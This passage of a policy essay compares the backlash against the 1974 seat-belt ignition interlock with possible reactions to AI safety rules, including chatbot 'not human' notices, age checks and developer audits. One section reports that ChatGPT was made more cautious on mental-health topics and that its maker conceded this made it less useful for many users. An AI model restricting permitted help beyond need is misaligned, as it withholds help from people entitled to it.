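For that study, NHTSA interviewed drivers about a transmission interlock, which lets the engine start but keeps the car out of gear until the driver buckles up. More than 85 percent thought it would be effective, but fewer than half found it acceptable. Of the people who rarely or never wore a belt, 71 percent found it unacceptable. The committee noted that engineers could avoid many of the old complaints by letting an unbelted driver start the car, reverse and perhaps move slowly.

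In 2017, the Insurance Institute tested a gearshift interlock on drivers who did not always buckle up. They wore belts more with the interlock than with a reminder, but some got around it by sitting on the belt, a trick Chrysler's safety engineer had described in the 1970s. The Institute also found that 32 percent of people favored an ignition interlock.

The 2012 law that lifted the limit on buzzers also required NHTSA to start work on a warning for rear seats. Under that law, NHTSA still cannot require interlocks (49 U.S.C. 30124), but it can accept one as a way of meeting a standard.

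The rear-seat rule took until January 2025, and NHTSA also used it to strengthen the front-seat warnings. If someone in front is unbelted, a light must stay on and a warning must sound for at least 30 seconds. Once the car reaches about 6 mph, the sound must continue until the person buckles up. This requirement comes close to the continuous buzzer that Congress outlawed in 1974.

The vast majority of 2022 models already had front-seat alerts lasting at least 90 seconds, which NHTSA took as evidence that consumers accept long reminders. The front-seat rule therefore fits Mashaw and Harfst's description of an agency that now mostly requires what the industry already does. The rear-seat requirement goes further, since only about 47 percent of 2022 models had any warning there.

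The main resistance has been over timing. Carmakers said they usually needed 24 to 36 months to validate new software on a single model, while the rule gave them 15 months for all their models. In April 2026, NHTSA postponed the deadlines to September 1, 2028 in an interim rule under the same title. They had been September 2026 for front seats and September 2027 for rear seats.

### The "kill switch" dispute

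In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. This requirement is closer to the old interlock, but the ban on belt interlocks does not apply because it covers only devices that respond to an unfastened belt.

Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", and posts on social media claim that the government will be able to shut down any 2027 car at will. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both reject that claim. The law calls for a system inside the car to judge the driver, and does not give officials remote control of the car. In November 2023 the House voted 229 to 201 against an amendment to cut off funding for the mandate, and a later repeal vote also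 failed.

False alarms are a more serious objection. Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports NHTSA's warning that even a 99.9 percent accurate system could make millions of mistakes a year. If that means one error per thousand trips, someone who drives three times a day would experience one about every eleven months. These errors would include letting impaired people drive as well as stopping sober ones.

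The law called for a final rule by November 2024. In late October 2026, according to Fix, NHTSA had still not issued one.

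## Does the interlock's failure carry over to AI safety rules?

The interlock story can be read as a warning about AI. On this reading, people will turn against a safeguard that they can see, that gets in their way and that sometimes breaks. Legislators will respond to the anger by repealing the safeguard, and the repeal will also delay better ones, as the 1974 Act helped to delay airbags. Anyone who wants AI safety rules to last should therefore be wary of rules that users will notice.

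No prominent text on AI policy seems to cite the interlock when making this argument. Two that discuss seat belts treat them as a success and don't mention the interlock. But Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies policy backlash, counts the interlock as an example of it, and his theory helps show when each part of the warning should come true.

### When a rule provokes a backlash

Patashnik argues in *Countermobilization* that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach, or threaten arrangements people are strongly attached to. The interlock did all three. It delayed drivers and stranded some of them, it let a federal agency decide whether they could start their own cars, and it disrupted a routine they went through several times a day.

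Anger is not enough to get a rule repealed, though. According to SoRelle's (2025) review of his book, Patashnik argues that opponents need motives, means and opportunities. Drivers in 1974 could write to Congress, and the House happened to be debating a vehicle safety bill that Wyman could amend. An equally annoying rule might survive if its opponents had no such opportunity. Patashnik also covers policies that caused no backlash, including the savings and loan bailout.

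SoRelle thinks his definition is too broad. She would keep the word "backlash" for reactions to a loss of status, and she doubts that patients who organize against the costs of their health plans are doing more than ordinary politics. By her standard, the reaction to the interlock might not count as a backlash, since most drivers who disabled it complained of inconvenience or discomfort. The lesson for AI would then be narrower, mostly that people shouldn't be forced to use a badly made product.

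*Limiting Policy Backlash*, an earlier article by Patashnik, notes that a backlash can weaken a policy's supporters in the next political dispute even if the policy survives. That fits Coleman's decision not to require airbags because he feared another revolt.

Backlash may also have become more common. Patashnik's *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (2022) examined *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned policy backlash, and found heightened opposition in the 2010s. Some of that may reflect journalists using the word "backlash" more often.

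A recent case from Germany suggests that opponents can make a rule look like overreach even if it has exceptions. Mother Jones (2026) describes a 2023 law that effectively banned new gas heating systems, with exemptions and subsidies. Opponents called it the "heating hammer", and far-right parties took it up. The law clearly hurt the governing coalition, but the climate economist Gernot Wagner overstates its effect when he says in the article that the government "basically fell" over it. The coalition broke up over the budget.

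### Seat belts as a success story

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, uses seat belts to argue that safety rules need not hold back a technology. It cites NHTSA's estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year. Its history of belts runs from the 1968 requirement through public opposition to belt laws in 1984 to today's acceptance, without mentioning the 1974 interlock.

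Arbel (2026), a law professor, thinks mandates on AI companies have little political support in the United States. In *Catalytic Regulation*, he proposes rewards instead, such as tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and a presidential medal. He bases his case on Volvo's decision in 1959 to share its three-point belt with competitors, and hopes the rewards would lead AI companies to compete on safety, as Volvo did.

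Both texts are mainly about how belts got into cars. The interlock was meant to get people to wear the belts they already had. AI safeguards could also go unused. A tax credit might get a company to build a good safety feature, but it wouldn't stop users from switching it off.

Bommasani and colleagues offer a test that seems to distinguish belts from the interlock. They say technology can thrive under regulation as long as, among other things, the policy "does not impair the use of the technology for its stated beneficial purpose". Belts pass this test because people can still drive a car fitted with them, while the interlock fails because it kept unbelted drivers, and some belted ones, from driving at all.

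However, the test doesn't explain why the 1974 Act also banned long buzzers, which didn't stop anyone from driving. A rule that doesn't interfere with a product's main use can still irritate people enough for Congress to ban it. The return of continuous warnings in NHTSA's 2025 rule suggests that the public's tolerance also depends on what it is used to.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

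Some AI rules are user-facing, meaning that people notice their effects while using a product. The clearest examples are state laws on companion chatbots, AI systems that can sustain something like a relationship with a user. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, counts about 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026 and 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July.

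Three of these laws require repeated notices: the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| State | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York | "Not human" notice at the start and every three hours | Same as adults |
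| California | "Not human" notice if a reasonable person could be misled | "Not human" notice, plus a reminder of this and to take a break every three hours |
| Washington | "Not human" notice at the start and every three hours | "Not human" notice at the start and every hour |

None of these notices stops the conversation, so they are closer to the short, ineffective chime that followed the ban than to an interlock. By this comparison, users are more likely to ignore the notices than to protest against them.

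In *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*, Subramanian (2026), a product designer, expects the interlock's failure to carry over to AI safety rules. She warns of "banner blindness", the habit of overlooking a message that is always there. Ignoring a chatbot's message is easier than getting around the interlock, which took pliers or a trick with the belt.

Nobody seems to have tested the notices in a proper trial. The most direct discussion is a commentary by Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them (Michigan State University, 2026). Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence does not support the idea that people would be less attached if they remembered they were talking to a chatbot. Some users may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them.

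The two researchers also think the notices could do harm. In the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point out that people who get comfort from a chatbot can be saddened by the thought that it is not a person. In the most extreme case, they say, a reminder could encourage a suicidal user to try to join the chatbot in its own reality, a wish that appeared in the final message of a young person who died by suicide. That message is evidence that the wish exists, but not that a reminder would cause it.

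Supporters of reminders can accept that users know they are talking to an AI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told Gothamist, in *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, that people start treating a chatbot as human even when they know it's an AI, and that the reminder interrupts this process. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* also calls for regular reminders instead of one-time notices. JCOTS concedes that there is little evidence linking particular design features to harm across the population, but argues that the worst cases are bad enough to act on, and that waiting for proof about social media left harms unaddressed for years.

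Bores's defense makes the California test harder to apply. A notice every three hours hardly matters to someone using a chatbot as a research tool. But someone who wants company may use it mainly for the feeling of talking to somebody, which the notice is meant to disturb.

In *The case for treating adults as adults*, the civil liberties group FIRE objects to using the law to crack down on chatbots just because some adults say they were harmed. Members of Congress made a similar objection to the interlock. The objection is strongest against New York's and Washington's notices, which adults also get. California limits its break reminders to users the company knows are minors, and few people think it is paternalistic to give children protections that adults don't get. Free-speech lawyers may have a stronger objection than users, since JCOTS reports a debate over whether restrictions on chatbots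 violate a right to receive speech.

### Age checks

An age check resembles the interlock more than a reminder does, because a person who fails the check can't use the product. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate, would require users of AI companions to have an account and a verified age, and would bar minors from using them. The House has passed the KIDS Act, which would require platforms with sexually explicit material to check ages and chatbots to remind minors to take breaks. JCOTS lists both bills, and neither had become law by its August report.

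An adult whom the system mistakes for a child is in much the same position as a belted driver whose car won't start. JCOTS, citing Pew, says about half of American adults use chatbots, which is roughly 130 million people. If all of them had to pass an age check that wrongly rejected 1 percent, a rate used here only for illustration, about 1.3 million would be locked out. Many of them could presumably get in by showing an identity document. But having to hand over a driver's license is also annoying, and JCOTS warns that age checks may lead companies to collect more data on minors.

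There is little evidence on how people would evade or resent legally required age checks for chatbots. The closest evidence concerns OpenAI's own parental controls. CHILD USA, a child protection group, criticizes them because parents have to opt in, the detection systems are imperfect, and the controls are easy to get around.

JCOTS prefers a softer design, in which chatbots would restrict romantic and flattering behavior by default and adults could unlock that behavior through an account. This is like an interlock with a legal off switch, so annoyed users would have much less to complain about. But the people most at risk may be the first to use the switch. In 1974, the people who drove the most were also the most likely to report a disabled interlock.

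### When companies restrict their own chatbots

Users have already reacted angrily to restrictions on chatbots, but mostly to ones that companies chose themselves. In 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious in conversations that touched on mental health, and many users objected. In October of that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems, and said the company would relax them.

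*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year. After an update made the chatbot more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, reacted with something like grief, and left. The case shows how strong the attachment can be, though a single post isn't evidence of how common it is. Patashnik expects attachment to an existing arrangement to be one cause of backlash.

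There was no law to repeal, so this anger isn't evidence of a backlash against regulation. OpenAI could change course on its own, and the Reddit user could stop using its chatbot, but someone buying a new car in 1974 had almost no way to avoid the interlock. If a law forced every company to make its chatbots more distant, users who hated the change couldn't switch to a warmer one. They would have a reason to blame legislators, and companies might encourage them to. Still, none of the three state laws requires companies to make chatbots colder toward adults.

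### Rules that fall on developers

Other AI rules are developer-facing, meaning they apply to the companies that build models. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues also noted bills in Illinois and New York that would require yearly outside audits of developers. The safety commitments that developers signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul are voluntary, so legislators cannot repeal them.

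AI safety rules that require audits and incident reports don't cause the everyday irritation that turned drivers against the interlock, because most users will never see either. They are also less paternalistic, because an unbelted driver mainly endangered himself, while a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack harms strangers. Bommasani and colleagues make a related point about their own seat belt comparison, noting that a belt lets individuals reduce their own risk, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely.

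Safety rules can still burden users indirectly, since an audit might delay a model, raise its price or lead the developer to drop a feature. People seldom miss a feature they never had, so a delay will probably cause less anger than the removal of something they use every day. But they also won't notice when a rule prevents a disaster. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that rules aimed at future risks are easy to oppose because their drawbacks come first and they are unlikely to make anyone's life tangibly better in the near term.

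Opposition to AI safety rules can also form without angry users. Leicht's example is SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He writes that many of its critics kept opposing it after its sponsors made concessions, and he expected them to organize faster the next time. He was only partly right, since California enacted SB 53, a milder law, in 2025.

In 2025 some Republicans proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) traces the proposal to the "Tech Right", the technology wing of Trump's coalition, and says it would also have nullified existing state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Arbel says that even light rules meet organized resistance from the technology lobby. Companies can also weaken a user-facing rule before it reaches users. According to JCOTS, many advocacy groups withdrew their support for California's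 chatbot law after changes that industry had requested.

The airbag is a better comparison than the interlock for rules like these. Carmakers fought the passive restraint rule before any driver had a reason to complain about it, and delayed it for years. They had what Patashnik calls the means and the opportunity, and the expected cost gave them a motive.

### What the polls can predict

Most Americans say they want AI rules. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. A newer Ipsos survey, cited by JCOTS, found that 60 percent favored government regulation to ensure that AI outputs do not cause harm. The questions differ too much for the lower number to show that support has fallen.

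Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicted a backlash against AI itself, with demands for more government intervention. Local opposition to new data centers may be part of that backlash. But those opponents often talk about utility bills, water and air pollution, so their opposition is weak evidence of support for model audits and even weaker evidence that people would tolerate a pop-up.

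What people want in principle is also a poor predictor of what they will put up with every day. Most of the drivers NHTSA interviewed about a transmission interlock expected it to work, but fewer than half found it acceptable. Few of the drivers who disabled or cheated the 1974 interlock objected to it on principle. A 1973 survey on whether cars should be safer would have revealed almost none of the problems that followed.

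Polls can also mislead in the other direction. Most people opposed seat belt laws in 1984, but the laws lasted. Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change* summarizes experiments that may help explain why. People who read about a vaccine mandate or a motorway speed limit as something already in place reported less anger than those who read about it as a future change, whatever they thought of the policy.

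However, the participants only read about these rules, whereas drivers had to live with the interlock, and more of them bypassed it as the months passed. An hourly notice will also reappear in every long conversation, so people may get used to it or get tired of it. Washington's law will start to provide evidence on this in 2027, if somebody records how often young users dismiss the notice or switch to a chatbot that doesn't show one.
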